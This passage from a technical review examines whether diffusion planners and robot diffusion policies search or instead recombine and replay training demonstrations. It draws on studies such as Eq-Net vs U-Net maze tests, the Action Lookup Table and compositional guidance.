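Janner and colleagues attributed Diffuser's joins to a small receptive field and illustrated the idea with a single-convolution network. But they trained a U-Net, which repeatedly shortens the array and then lengthens it. Each position in the shortened array summarizes several time steps, so even a small kernel covers a large part of the trajectory. Shortening also breaks shift equivariance, because moving a pattern by one step changes which steps the network groups together.

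Clark and Shkurti confirmed the second point with a test. They fed each network an array of zeros with a patch of noise in the middle, then moved the patch by 40 positions. Eq-Net's output moved with the patch and kept its shape, but the U-Net's output changed. The 2022 explanation therefore describes Eq-Net better than it describes Diffuser.

Clark and Shkurti suspect three causes for the earlier signs of stitching in Diffuser. Most of the earlier tasks had thousands of training trajectories, the D4RL mazes didn't require stitching, and many experiments used plans of only 32 steps, with replanning between them.

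### Mosaics of training examples

The two properties come from research on images. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a perfectly trained denoiser would be useless for making anything new. Given a noisy array x, the estimate with the lowest average error is a weighted mean of the training examples xᵢ:

estimate = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − √ᾱ xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ))

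Here ᾱ is the noise factor from the training formula, close to 1 when little noise remains. The examples nearest to x get the most weight. Each denoising step moves x toward them, which raises the weight of the nearest one. By the end, one example has nearly all the weight, so the sampler returns a copy of it.

A local network can't compute these weights, because its output at each position depends only on a window around that position. The best it can do is weigh the examples separately for each window. Distant parts of a sample can then come to match different examples. If the network is also shift equivariant, it processes a window the same way wherever it lies in the array, so each part can come to match a patch from any location in any example. The resulting sample is a mosaic of training patches that fit their surroundings.

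A numerical example in the small maze shows the difference. Suppose a partly denoised plan resembles the first recording on the way to E and the second recording after E. The squared distances below are invented, √ᾱ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and 1 − ᾱ is 0.1.

| Part of the plan | Distance to A, B, E, H, I | Distance to A, D, E, F, I | Weight of the first recording, whole plan | Weight of the first recording, each part separately |
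|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.2 | 1.0 | 88% | 98% |
| E to I | 1.0 | 0.6 | 88% | 12% |

Two denoisers start from the same noisy plan. One adds up the distances over the whole plan, 1.2 against 1.6, and moves both parts toward the first recording. The other works locally, moving the parts toward different recordings, and ends with the plan A, B, E, F, I. Neither denoiser compares two complete routes by quality.

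Kamb and Ganguli give an even simpler case with two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could return only those two images, but a local denoiser with 3 × 3 windows can return an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, in which every pixel has the majority color of the 3 × 3 square centered on it.

The theory also predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli calculated outputs directly from the training images, fitting only the window size at each denoising stage, and compared them with the outputs of trained networks given the same starting noise. For convolutional networks, the median r², a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each of four image collections. For a U-Net with attention it was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory that assumes the network only copies training images. So the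 theory is less accurate for networks with attention, including the DiT.

It reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so separate parts of the image can each become a leg without any check on the total number of legs. A robot plan with the same fault might consist of familiar movements but try to stack the same cube twice.

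A local network can still produce poor results. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The variant with the largest receptive field mostly copied the photographs, the standard one produced fairly realistic new faces, and the one with the smallest produced badly distorted ones. Reducing the number of channels without changing the receptive field blurred the faces. Similarly, when Clark and Shkurti used only medium-sized kernels in Eq-Net, the routes had the right shape but lay slightly to one side of the corridors, so nearly all of them hit obstacles.

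### Four networks on the same unseen pairs

For the test with goals, Clark and Shkurti used a 5 × 5 maze and trained on about 200 random walks between points on its edge. They tested every pair of edge points that never appeared together in a training walk.

Two of the four networks had only one of the properties. One was a U-Net trained with shift augmentation, which cuts a random length off the start of a training trajectory and repeats the last state to fill the end. This teaches the network approximate shift equivariance without making it local. The other was Eq-Net with a position encoding, which adds inputs that identify each time step's place in the plan. The third column below applies the mosaic theory to trajectories.

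| Network | Properties | What the theory would let it produce | Attempts completed | Distinct successful paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Neither | Copies of recordings | 0% | 0 |
| U-Net with shift augmentation | Approximate equivariance | Copies moved earlier or later | 0.44% | 0.09 |
| Eq-Net with position encoding | Locality | Joined pieces, each at its original time | 13.39% | 11.16 |
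| Eq-Net | Both | Joined pieces at any time | 83.8% | 116.8 |

Copying a recording can't solve these pairs, whatever the speed or starting time, because no recording contains both the start and the goal. This fits the near-zero results of the two U-Nets.

The large gap between the two versions of Eq-Net on the edge-to-edge pairs probably comes from timing. Suppose the recordings in the small maze are D, E, F and A, B, E, H, and the network must find a route from D to H. The correct route is D, E, H, in which the move from E to H comes second, but in the recording it comes third. A network that has learned this move only as a third move can't easily use it earlier. In the corner-to-corner maze, every recorded route reaches a given crossing after the same number of moves, so pieces of different routes can be joined without changing their timing.

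Eq-Net's smaller size is another possible explanation, since smaller networks may memorize less. Its maze version takes up 61 megabytes, compared with the U-Net's 120. But adding a position encoding cut Eq-Net's completion from 83.8% to 13.39% while barely changing its size. Clark and Shkurti chose an encoding that reveals each step's exact position, as a worst case. Weaker clues about position, like those a U-Net gets from shortening the array, might reduce completion less.

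Didactic, the task with only three recordings, gave a similar result. Two recordings show the arm picking up and placing a cube within one of two areas, and the third shows it moving between the areas. In the test, the arm must pick up a cube in one area and place it in the other. Eq-Net succeeded in 77% of attempts, and the U-Net and DiT never succeeded. Three recordings are enough if a model can reuse their parts, so Eq-Net's success is little evidence of search.

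Image generation offers comparable evidence. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models to place simple objects at requested locations, using pictures with one to three objects. One model that received only a single object's location during training could later place at most two objects. Bradley then changed the network so that each part of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and nearby requests. With the same training data, it could place up to nine. Planning in the maze requires more than this, because a goal has to affect steps far away in the plan, while a request for an object affects only the pixels around it.

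### More recordings have a similar effect

With enough training data, the U-Net stops copying and produces new routes. Clark and Shkurti trained all three networks on differently sized versions of the corner-to-corner dataset. Eq-Net began producing new routes at roughly 56 recordings, the DiT at 560 and the U-Net at 5,600. Each network finished the maze slightly less often around its own threshold.

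The standard dataset of 316 recordings lies between the thresholds of Eq-Net and the DiT, so the apparent size of the contrast depends partly on the size of the dataset. With 10,000 recordings, a researcher could have concluded that all three networks compose well. Even 5,600 recordings include less than 1% of the possible routes, but they can cover nearly all of the passages between crossings, because the maze has only a few hundred.

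To see what the extra data changed, Clark and Shkurti measured how strongly each input position affected the output at the middle of a plan, then found the window around the middle that accounted for half of the total effect. In all three networks, this window tended to be smaller after training on more data, mainly in the later denoising steps. Eq-Net's window was the smallest throughout. The U-Net and DiT had apparently learned to rely more on nearby positions, although their designs didn't force them to.

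The small maze suggests why. In its two recordings, every walker who passes B later passes H. A network whose output at H can depend on B will learn this as a rule, although nothing in the maze requires it. If more walkers pass B and then go to F, the rule stops reducing the training error. The connection between each step and its neighbors remains useful, because a walker can't jump. So with little data, a network with a wide receptive field can learn more coincidences.

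Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue for this explanation in images. They show that the best possible linear denoiser has similar locality to a deep network, and trace that locality to correlations between pixels. This challenges the part of Kamb and Ganguli's account that attributes locality to convolution. Levine and Weiss reply that the data can't be the whole explanation, because their U-Nets differed even when trained on the same faces. The planning results support both positions, since a network's design determines how much data it needs before it starts to compose.

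A single completion rate may also hide a mixture of copying and composing. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that one image model tends to copy training images that have few close neighbors in the dataset and to produce new images where examples are dense. By analogy, a planner might repeat recordings in a corner of the maze that walkers seldom visited and join them freely in the busy center. The average completion rate over held-out pairs would then depend on where those pairs lie.

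### Replanning and chunks

Other planners get locality and shift equivariance from how they are trained and run. Diffusion Policy, a widely used robot control method, generates a short sequence of actions from the latest observations, carries them out, and then generates the next sequence. Its training examples are short windows from anywhere in a demonstration, so it can't rely much on distant steps or on the time since the start. CompDiffuser generates several overlapping chunks of a plan, each conditioned on its neighbors.

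Clark and Shkurti found that both methods composed about as well as Eq-Net on simulated manipulation tasks. In the maze, CompDiffuser often sent the point into obstacles because its trajectories were poor where chunks overlapped. A method that replans can also reach a new goal without generating a complete route to it, so an observer who sees only the finished path could easily mistake a series of short continuations for a plan made at the start.

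Locality can make a model fail when an early event matters much later. If a robot arm has to return a piece of fruit to its original place, a model with a short memory can recover from a disturbance but lose the information about where the fruit came from, as happened in an experiment that Clark and Shkurti mention. The same loss of distant information that helps a model join recordings makes it fail at this task.

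### What the comparison implies about search

The comparison with the other networks makes it less likely that Eq-Net reached new goals by planning, though its 83.8% alone might suggest that it did. Its advantage came from removing information, first about distant steps and then about time. If the network recombines local pieces of recorded routes, this removal should help, because that information ties each piece to its original recording. A system that compares whole routes would probably not do better when each part of its computation has access to less of the route.

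A defender of planning could answer that every network has some ability to search and that copying overrides it in the U-Net. Eq-Net would then succeed because nothing interferes. One way to test this is to give the networks more computation, since a search usually finds more when it runs longer. Clark and Shkurti varied the number of denoising steps in the corner-to-corner maze:

| Denoising steps | U-Net, completed | U-Net, novel | Eq-Net, completed | Eq-Net, novel |
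|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.9% | 0% | 10.5% | 68.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 81.0% |

With more steps, Eq-Net finished much more often, but how often it combined recordings barely changed. The U-Net also finished more often with more steps, even though it only copied recordings, so the higher completion rate isn't a sign of search either. A route in this maze fails if it touches an obstacle, so the extra steps probably helped by removing small errors.

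The test used routes between two fixed corners rather than the held-out pairs, so it doesn't show whether more steps help a model find a way to an unfamiliar goal. They might, even if they don't help it mix familiar routes. Repeating the test on the held-out pairs would be more informative, especially if success on long routes kept rising after the plans had stopped touching obstacles.

Eq-Net's routes are also varied, which suggests sampling more than a search for the best route. It found about 117 distinct successful paths, whereas a system that compared routes by length would tend to return the shortest ones. This is weak evidence, however, because a search that stops at the first route it finds could be just as varied.

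### Could two fixed ends produce a weak search?

The influence of a fixed start and goal spreads inward through a local network's plan, as in the averaging of five points, and segments that fit replace those that don't.

The mosaic formula slightly strengthens the case for calling this a search. At every position, the weights in effect compare many recorded stretches and favor those that fit the current surroundings, and the goal's influence changes which stretches fit as it arrives. The process therefore compares alternatives and can change which one it favors, but only for one short stretch at a time, much like solving a jigsaw puzzle by matching edges. It never compares complete routes, as one would when trying several ways through a maze.

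This limitation would matter most if an early choice turned out badly. In planners that work in chunks, for example, two chunks can take different routes around the same obstacle. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two neighboring chunks that share a stretch where valid positions lie near +1 or −1. If one chunk pulls toward +1 and the other toward −1, the pulls nearly cancel and the plan can end up near 0, inside the obstacle.

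If each of M chunks independently chose one of two sides with equal probability, all of them would agree with probability

(1/2)^(M − 1)

which is 50% for two chunks and about 6% for five. In practice, neighboring chunks influence each other during denoising, and Lee and colleagues report that the decline is slower than this. So passing information between neighbors does settle some conflicts. It leaves many others, since only 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans for a giant maze avoided the walls, depending on the task.

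Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, traced part of the problem to the random numbers from which denoising starts. They gave neighboring chunks partly shared noise, while each chunk's own noise kept its usual distribution. In a simplified model where the sign of one random number decides the side, two chunks whose numbers have correlation χ agree with probability

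1/2 + arcsin(χ)/π

This is 50% without correlation and 67% when χ is 0.5. The change raised success on long maze tasks, although the planner learned nothing new about the maze and compared no additional routes. A process that could reliably detect and undo a conflict would depend much less on its starting noise. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* is one attempt to fix such conflicts by adding an explicit search.

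Eq-Net denoises one continuous plan, so it has no chunk boundaries and may be less prone to these conflicts. But distant parts of its plan also begin with independent noise, and they can influence each other only through the steps between them. The 5 × 5 maze wouldn't reveal much of this weakness because its obstacles are separate blocks with passages all around them. It has no long dead ends, so a route with a poor turn can usually still reach the goal. Local recombination should do well there, so success is very weak evidence of search.

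A network with only local interactions can still search, though. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) describes networks of simple cells that find shortest paths on a grid, even though each cell interacts only with its neighbors. One rule that works gives the goal a distance of 0 and has every other open cell repeatedly set its distance to one more than the smallest distance next to it. The distances spread through all the corridors at once, including dead ends, and a walker can then reach the goal by moving to cells with smaller distances. The grid can track many routes at once because each cell stands for a place. Each position in Eq-Net's plan stands for a time and holds the coordinates of a single point, so the plan has no comparable place to store a second route while Eq-Net works on the first.

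## Robot policies that replay their demonstrations

Diffusion Policy, which combined familiar movements about as well as Eq-Net, generates only a short sequence of actions at a time. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a real robot arm to test whether these sequences are copies of the training data.

A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million weights but learns from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers usually keep training it after its error on unseen demonstrations starts to rise, although that rise is normally a sign of memorization and a reason to stop. He and colleagues tried stopping when this error was lowest, at about step 650. The policy still couldn't reproduce the movements in its own training set at that point, so it apparently has to overfit to work at all.

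### Thirty cups and a picture of a cat

The robot's task was to grasp a cup. The researchers recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup at evenly spaced positions, but left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They recorded only one demonstration per position, so the policy never had to choose between two ways of reaching the same cup. It received images from a fixed camera and from one on the robot's wrist. After confirming that it could repeat the 30 demonstrations, the researchers changed the scene in four ways:

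| Change | What they expected from a policy that generalizes |
|---|---|
| Cup placed between recorded positions | A blend of the neighboring movements |
| Cup moved slowly through the empty square | Some blending, with worse performance in the middle |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Gradually worse movements |
| Extra objects, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog instead of the fixed camera's image | Worse movements as the disturbance grows, and erratic ones for the cat and dog |

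To measure copying, they defined a similarity score:

S = 1 − d₁/d₂

Here d₁ is the average distance from the policy's output to the nearest training sequence, and d₂ is the distance between that sequence and the second-nearest training sequence. Suppose the two training sequences are 10 cm apart. An output that stays 0.2 cm from the nearest one scores 1 − 0.2/10 = 0.98, so it is a replay. An output that runs halfway between them is 5 cm from each and scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

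The meaning of a score depends on the cup's position. If the cup moves steadily from one recorded position to the next and the policy blends the two movements perfectly, d₁ rises from 0 to 5 cm and falls back to 0, so the average score is 0.75. The test best distinguishes replay from blending when the cup is near the midpoint.

He and colleagues report that the policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence in every scenario. When the cup was at a recorded position, the score was close to 1. When it was between recorded positions, the output closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations. With distractors in the scene, the score stayed near 1, and the policy tended to copy the same one or two demonstrations. Even when shown a picture of a cat or dog, the policy closely copied a recorded movement. This is a little less strange than it sounds, because the picture replaced only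 the fixed camera's image and the cup was still at a recorded position. The score also doesn't measure whether a movement was useful, so a policy that copies the wrong demonstration can score 1.

*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, an extended version of the study, trained two other policies on the same data. Both blended movements from the demonstrations. ACT, which generates action sequences with a transformer, performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes, while GR00T, a general robot model with extensive earlier training, performed well. So the small dataset alone doesn't force a policy to copy its demonstrations.

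An online summary of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* gives Diffusion Policy scores of 0.94 at recorded positions, 0.84 with distractors and 0.69 in the empty square. If these figures are right, the case for replay is weakest in the square, where the score is below the 0.75 that perfect blending between two neighbors would average. The summary gives ACT a score of 0.47 at recorded positions, where perfect blending would score 1. A low score can therefore mean that a policy is inaccurate, and doesn't show that it worked out a new movement.

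### Building the lookup table

If the policy works like a lookup table, an actual table should perform as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). They trained a small network to turn the camera images, and optionally the arm's position, into a short list of numbers. The network learned to produce similar numbers for two altered versions of the same moment and dissimilar numbers for different moments. The table stores these numbers for every moment of every demonstration. When the robot runs, a program finds the stored moment most similar to the current one and plays back the actions that followed it. If no stored moment is similar enough, the program flags the scene as unfamiliar.

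The researchers also tried a k-d tree, a standard nearest-neighbor method that compared raw images pixel by pixel. The first two rows below are for cups at recorded positions.

| | Diffusion Policy | ALT | k-d tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstration retrieved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task completed | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Time per output | 2.65 s | 0.009 s | 0.09 s |
| Model size | 5.3 GB | 45.5 MB | – |

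ALT was about 300 times faster than Diffusion Policy and used less than a hundredth of the memory. In seven disturbed scenes, Diffusion Policy followed the correct demonstration five times. ALT, with its more permissive threshold, also did so five times and flagged the other two scenes as unfamiliar.

The equal success rates show that retrieval is enough for this task, which isn't surprising when the cup is where it was during a demonstration. The evidence that Diffusion Policy itself retrieves comes from the similarity scores, not the success rates, and particularly from the scores for cups between recorded positions.

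### Why a few demonstrations lead to copying

He and colleagues illustrated the cause by training small diffusion models on a much simpler problem, generating points on the outline of a star. They varied the network size and the number of training points.

| | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 weights | Erratic points | Roughly a hexagon |
| About 9.5 million weights | Copies of the training points | The whole star |

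A later version of the study by He and colleagues used 3,000 points as its small dataset and found the same pattern, so whether a dataset is small depends on the size of the network. Robot policies with many millions of weights and a few dozen demonstrations are in the same position as the large network with few points. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with an ellipse, even that network didn't only copy its training points; it also filled in stretches where they were close together.

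The formula for the ideal denoiser, which weights training examples by their distance from the noisy array, explains much of this. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, extend it to robots by adding the distance between observations. The weight of demonstration moment i is

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖a − Gâᵢ‖² / 2σ² − ‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where a is the noisy action sequence, âᵢ is the recorded one, and G and σ depend on the noise level. The current observation is z and the recorded one is zᵢ. The width h controls how far a demonstration's influence extends to other observations.

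Early in denoising, the first term is nearly the same for every demonstration, so the weights depend mostly on the observations. Suppose h is 0.5 and the two nearest recorded observations are at distances 1 and 2. The nearer one gets about 400 times the weight of the other, and the policy replays its actions. If the demonstrations were ten times denser, the distances would be 0.1 and 0.2 and the weights about 51% and 49%. Mishra and Manchester also smooth the actions, which can then blend the two movements. Without smoothing, the formula would still end up returning one of the two recorded sequences.

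Camera images make copying more likely because they almost never repeat exactly. Each observation in an ordinary robot dataset therefore comes with only one recorded action sequence, as *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A large enough network that trains for long enough learns to return that sequence.

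### How a copied movement can succeed somewhere new

Suppose a gripper opens 2 cm wider than a cup, so it can be off-center by 1 cm in either direction. If the demonstrations place cups 2 cm apart along a line, a policy that only replays the nearest demonstration will grasp a cup anywhere between the first and last positions, even though nearly all of these positions are absent from the training data. Its success rate would be 100%, the same as for a policy that worked out a new movement for each cup, but its similarity score would be 1. The distance to the nearest training sequence is therefore a more direct measure of retrieval than the success rate.

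A policy that replans often can handle more situations by copying, because it can take each new sequence from a different demonstration. A video on Stanford MSL's project page, *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, shows ALT changing course immediately when someone moves the cup. Every short sequence in such a movement could score 1 even though the whole movement matches no demonstration. To distinguish replay from recombination, a tester would have to score both the short sequences and the whole movement.

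Harder tasks leave less room for error. Mishra and Manchester tested a nearest-neighbor policy on standard simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each. They compared it with their smoothed formula, which also needs no training, and with published results for a transformer version of Diffusion Policy:

| Task | Nearest neighbor | Smoothed formula | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a block to a target | 63% | 80% | 79% |
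| Can | 2% | 29% | 100% |
| Square | 14% | 80% | 89% |
| Transport | 1% | 59% | 84% |
| Tool Hang | 7% | 20% | 87% |

The Push-T figures give the share of the target area covered, and the others are success rates. Pure lookup is too weak to explain most of these results, but averaging recorded actions makes up much of the difference on Square and Transport. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, by Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), trains a network to predict an action from the nearest demonstrations and from how the current state differs from each.

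A poor measure of distance may explain part of the gap between the nearest-neighbor policy and Diffusion Policy. The nearest-neighbor policy compared the positions of the arm and objects using a fixed formula, whereas ALT used learned image features. Lookup with a better measure might score higher, so these scores are only a lower limit on what retrieval can achieve.

### Harder tasks and larger datasets

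In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) accept that the lookup hypothesis might explain success on simple tasks such as Can, but argue that it can't explain success on Tool Hang, which requires more precision and involves more contact. Nearest-neighbor lookup scored only 2% on Can, which suggests that lookup doesn't explain success there either, at least with that distance measure.

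Pan and colleagues prefer a measure that allows for blending. They take the actions recorded at the nearest states and calculate how far the policy's action is from the closest combination of them. An action halfway between two demonstrations has no error on this measure, although its similarity score is 0.5. Generative policies stay closer to such combinations than networks trained to predict a single action directly, and Pan and colleagues think this helps explain why generative policies do better on precise tasks. Blending recorded actions, like copying one, doesn't require search.

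Chew Chia and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size separately, on an artificial task with four valid choices for each observation. Every action included 15 random numbers, so an output could closely match a whole training action only by copying it. Most outputs were copies when the model was trained on 1,000 examples, but almost none were with 100,000. At the smaller size, copying also became less common as test observations became less similar to the training data, whereas He and colleagues saw copies even in very unfamiliar scenes.

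When each observation came with only one recorded action, the policy trained on 1,000 examples nearly always made the same choice. Drawing 100 outputs instead of 10 barely increased the number of valid choices among them. A search program that compares a policy's outputs would therefore gain little from this one.

The largest robot models learn from far more data, but some show similar signs of recall. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that follow written instructions. All had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard LIBERO benchmark, whose test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks. When the researchers moved objects, the arm often reached for the old location. When they removed the target object, the arm still made its usual grasping motion. In one group of tasks with moved objects, the strongest model, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time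 and the other two never did.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models kept carrying out the original task after the researchers replaced the target in the instruction. The models failed on the new goal because they retrieved the movement that fit the scene.

These models were trained on larger datasets and then on LIBERO's own demonstrations, so the recall may come mainly from that last, narrower stage. Chew Chia and colleagues leave open whether large robot models still have too little data to stop copying. Failures on moved objects can't settle this, because a model that fails might be either copying a demonstration or blending movements badly. Measuring how far its outputs are from the nearest training sequences as the objects are moved would distinguish the two.

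## Plans that must satisfy several constraints at once

A robot that can only copy demonstrations should fail when a task combines two requirements that no demonstration meets together. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, report that a diffusion planner, Decision Diffuser, handled such combinations. They trained it on trajectories with one label each, such as "block A ends up above block B" or "the robot runs with a bounding gait", and asked for two labels together at test time.

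Decision Diffuser uses the same kind of U-Net as Diffuser but generates only states. A small second network infers the action that leads from each planned state to the next. Training omits the label a quarter of the time, so the U-Net learns to estimate the noise in a trajectory x both with a label y, written ε(x, y), and without one, written ε(x, ∅). The difference between the two estimates represents the label's influence on the trajectory. The sampler multiplies this difference by a factor ω, which Ajay and colleagues set between 1.2 and 1.8.

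### One pull per condition

For two conditions, Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(τ) · p(y₁, y₂ | τ)

Now assume that the labels are independent once the trajectory is known. The last factor then splits into p(y₁ | τ) · p(y₂ | τ), and applying Bayes' rule to each part gives

p(τ | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(τ) · [p(τ | y₁) / p(τ)] · [p(τ | y₂) / p(τ)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient of a log probability is called a score, and a denoiser's noise estimate is proportional to the negative of the score. So the sampler can add noise estimates:

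ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω Σᵢ [ε(x, yᵢ) − ε(x, ∅)]

The independence assumption is harmless for a finished trajectory whose labels are facts about it. If we can see the finished tower, being told that A is above B adds nothing to what we know about B and C. The assumption fails when noise hides the tower. If all orders are equally likely, B is above C half the time, but knowing that A is above B lowers that chance to one in three. Ajay and colleagues found that the assumption need not hold strictly, as long as some trajectory can meet all the conditions.

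To exclude a condition, the sampler subtracts its guidance term instead of adding it, which amounts to dividing each trajectory's probability by p(y | τ). True negation would multiply by 1 − p(y | τ). If one trajectory has a 50% chance of fitting the unwanted label and another has a 1% chance, negation favors the second by a factor of about 2, while division favors it by a factor of 50. The demonstration in the Decision Diffuser experiments was also an easy test, because requiring block i above block j already rules out the excluded condition, block j above block i.

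### Filtering and building

The small maze with crossings A to I has six possible routes. If a user wants a route through both B and H, only A, B, E, H, I qualifies. The table applies the product rule to two datasets, one with all six routes equally common and one that lacks the qualifying route.

| Route | All six recorded: p given B | p given H | Combined | A-B-E-H-I missing: p given B | p given H | Combined |
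|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, F, I | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, E, F, I | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, E, H, I | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| A, D, E, F, I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D, E, H, I | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, D, G, H, I | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

With the full dataset, the rule finds the right route, but so would a program that deleted every recorded walk that missed B or H. With the smaller dataset, both the program and the rule leave nothing. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, that such a product can never give probability to something its parts rule out.

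A trained sampler might still produce A, B, E, H, I from the smaller dataset, because its scores are only approximate. The pull toward B acts mostly on the second position and the pull toward H on the fourth, and E is the only crossing that fits between them. That would be local recombination, but the model would at least have built the sequence itself, which success on the full dataset doesn't require.

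One of Ajay and colleagues' tests is clearly a filtering test. Some recorded trajectories end inside a circle of radius 1, others end outside a circle of radius 0.7, and the planner must produce a trajectory that ends between the two circles. It succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 100% for each condition alone. But trajectories labeled "inside the larger circle" could also end in the ring between the circles. If their endpoints were spread evenly over the larger circle, about half of them already met both conditions.

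The block-stacking test is harder to classify. Ajay and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations and asked for an order among three of the four blocks, which combines two pairwise labels. The figures are success rates with standard errors of about 3 points.

| Task | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, stacking | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| One constraint, rearrangement | 58.9% | 62.7% |
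| Several constraints, stacking | – | 60.3% |
| Several constraints, rearrangement | – | 67.2% |

BCQ and conservative Q-learning again scored zero. Nobody ran Diffuser on the combined constraints, so the most interesting results have no strong baseline for comparison. They do rule out one simple explanation for the stacking results, that the planner obeyed "A above B", ignored "B above C" and otherwise stacked at random. Such a planner would get the full order right in at most a third of its towers.

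Adding a constraint didn't lower the success rate, perhaps because the training data already included examples that satisfied several constraints at once. Each demonstration shows four blocks being stacked into a tower, which determines all six pairwise relations, although the label mentions only one. Four of the 24 possible towers have A above B above C, so if the orders were random, roughly 1,700 demonstrations showed that combination. Ajay and colleagues say that they never provided demonstrations of the combined constraints. This seems true of the labels, but some of the towers probably did satisfy the combined constraints. Rearrangement is the better test because it can require two towers, but they don't report those cases separately.

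They also combined running gaits on a simulated four-legged robot, with 2,500 demonstrations per gait. A classifier identified the gait from short stretches of movement. When they asked for a single gait, it classified the movement correctly as bounding 98.2% of the time and as pacing 97.7% of the time. When they asked for both, it classified the movement as bounding 60.1% of the time and as pacing 38.5% of the time. Giving the network both labels in a single input, instead of adding two noise estimates, produced no recognizable gait.

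No demonstration contains both gaits, so filtering can't explain this result. But the robot switches between bounding and pacing rather than doing both at once, which means the planner joined familiar stretches one after another. A program that changed the requested label halfway through might do as well, and that comparison would have been easy to run.

### Noise and multiplication in the wrong order

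Even with perfect networks, adding scores doesn't sample correctly from the product. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, trace the error to the intermediate noise levels. At each level, the sampler needs the score of the product after noise has blurred it. Adding the two scores blurs each distribution first and multiplies afterward, and

blur(p₁ · p₂) ≠ blur(p₁) · blur(p₂)

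except when there is no noise.

Suppose one constraint lets a robot cross a wall at 0 or 3 meters, and another lets it cross at 0 or 5 meters. Only 0 satisfies both. The table shows how probable 4 meters looks compared with 0.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct blurred product | Added scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 14% | 75% |
| 1 m | 0.03% | 36% |
| 0.5 m | almost 0 | 2% |

At high noise, adding the two constraints' scores makes 4 meters look nearly as good as 0, because 4 is close to 3, which one constraint allows, and to 5, which the other allows. A sample can settle near 4 early. As the noise falls, one constraint pulls it toward 3 and the other toward 5. The pulls cancel, so the sample stays near 4 and the robot drives into the wall.

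Du and colleagues address this by taking extra steps before each reduction in noise. Each step moves the sample slightly along the sum of the scores, then adds fresh noise. That sum correctly describes the product of the blurred distributions, so the steps can make the sample follow that product at every noise level. The sequence of products ends at the right one once the noise is gone. In the wall example, the extra steps give a sample near 4 meters many chances to move back to 0 while the noise is still large enough to carry it there.

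On simple two-dimensional products, ordinary sampling gave an average log-likelihood of −6.47 (higher is better). With as much computation as the corrected samplers, it reached −2.92, while the best correction method for the same kind of network reached 2.40. So more denoising steps help, but less than additional steps at a fixed noise level.

In a second experiment, researchers combined conditions on the positions of one to five objects in an image, using networks that output an energy, a number that is low for likely samples. With five objects, corrections raised accuracy from 51.0% to 72.7%. With one object, they raised it from 71.0% to 91.6%, nearly the same gain, even though there were no conditions to combine. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from repairing ordinary sampling errors.

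The most accurate correction methods also compare each altered sample with the current one and sometimes reject the change. This is search only in a minimal sense, because the altered sample is usually a slightly different version of the same plan. Corrected sampling can take five times as long.

### Conditions that keep to separate parts

In one situation, blurring and multiplying can happen in either order. Bradley and colleagues prove that ordinary diffusion sampling composes correctly if each condition controls its own part of the array and leaves the rest as it is in a shared background, and if the parts are independent. Sampling can then produce results that none of the separate distributions could.

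How well constraints combine depends heavily on the background distribution that the rule divides by. The Decision Diffuser rule uses p(τ), the distribution of all training examples. When Bradley and colleagues tried this with training images that each contained one object, requests for several objects often produced none. Dividing by the distribution of empty scenes instead let them compose several objects, though quality declined as they added more. The Decision Diffuser rule did work when the training images already contained other objects at random places.

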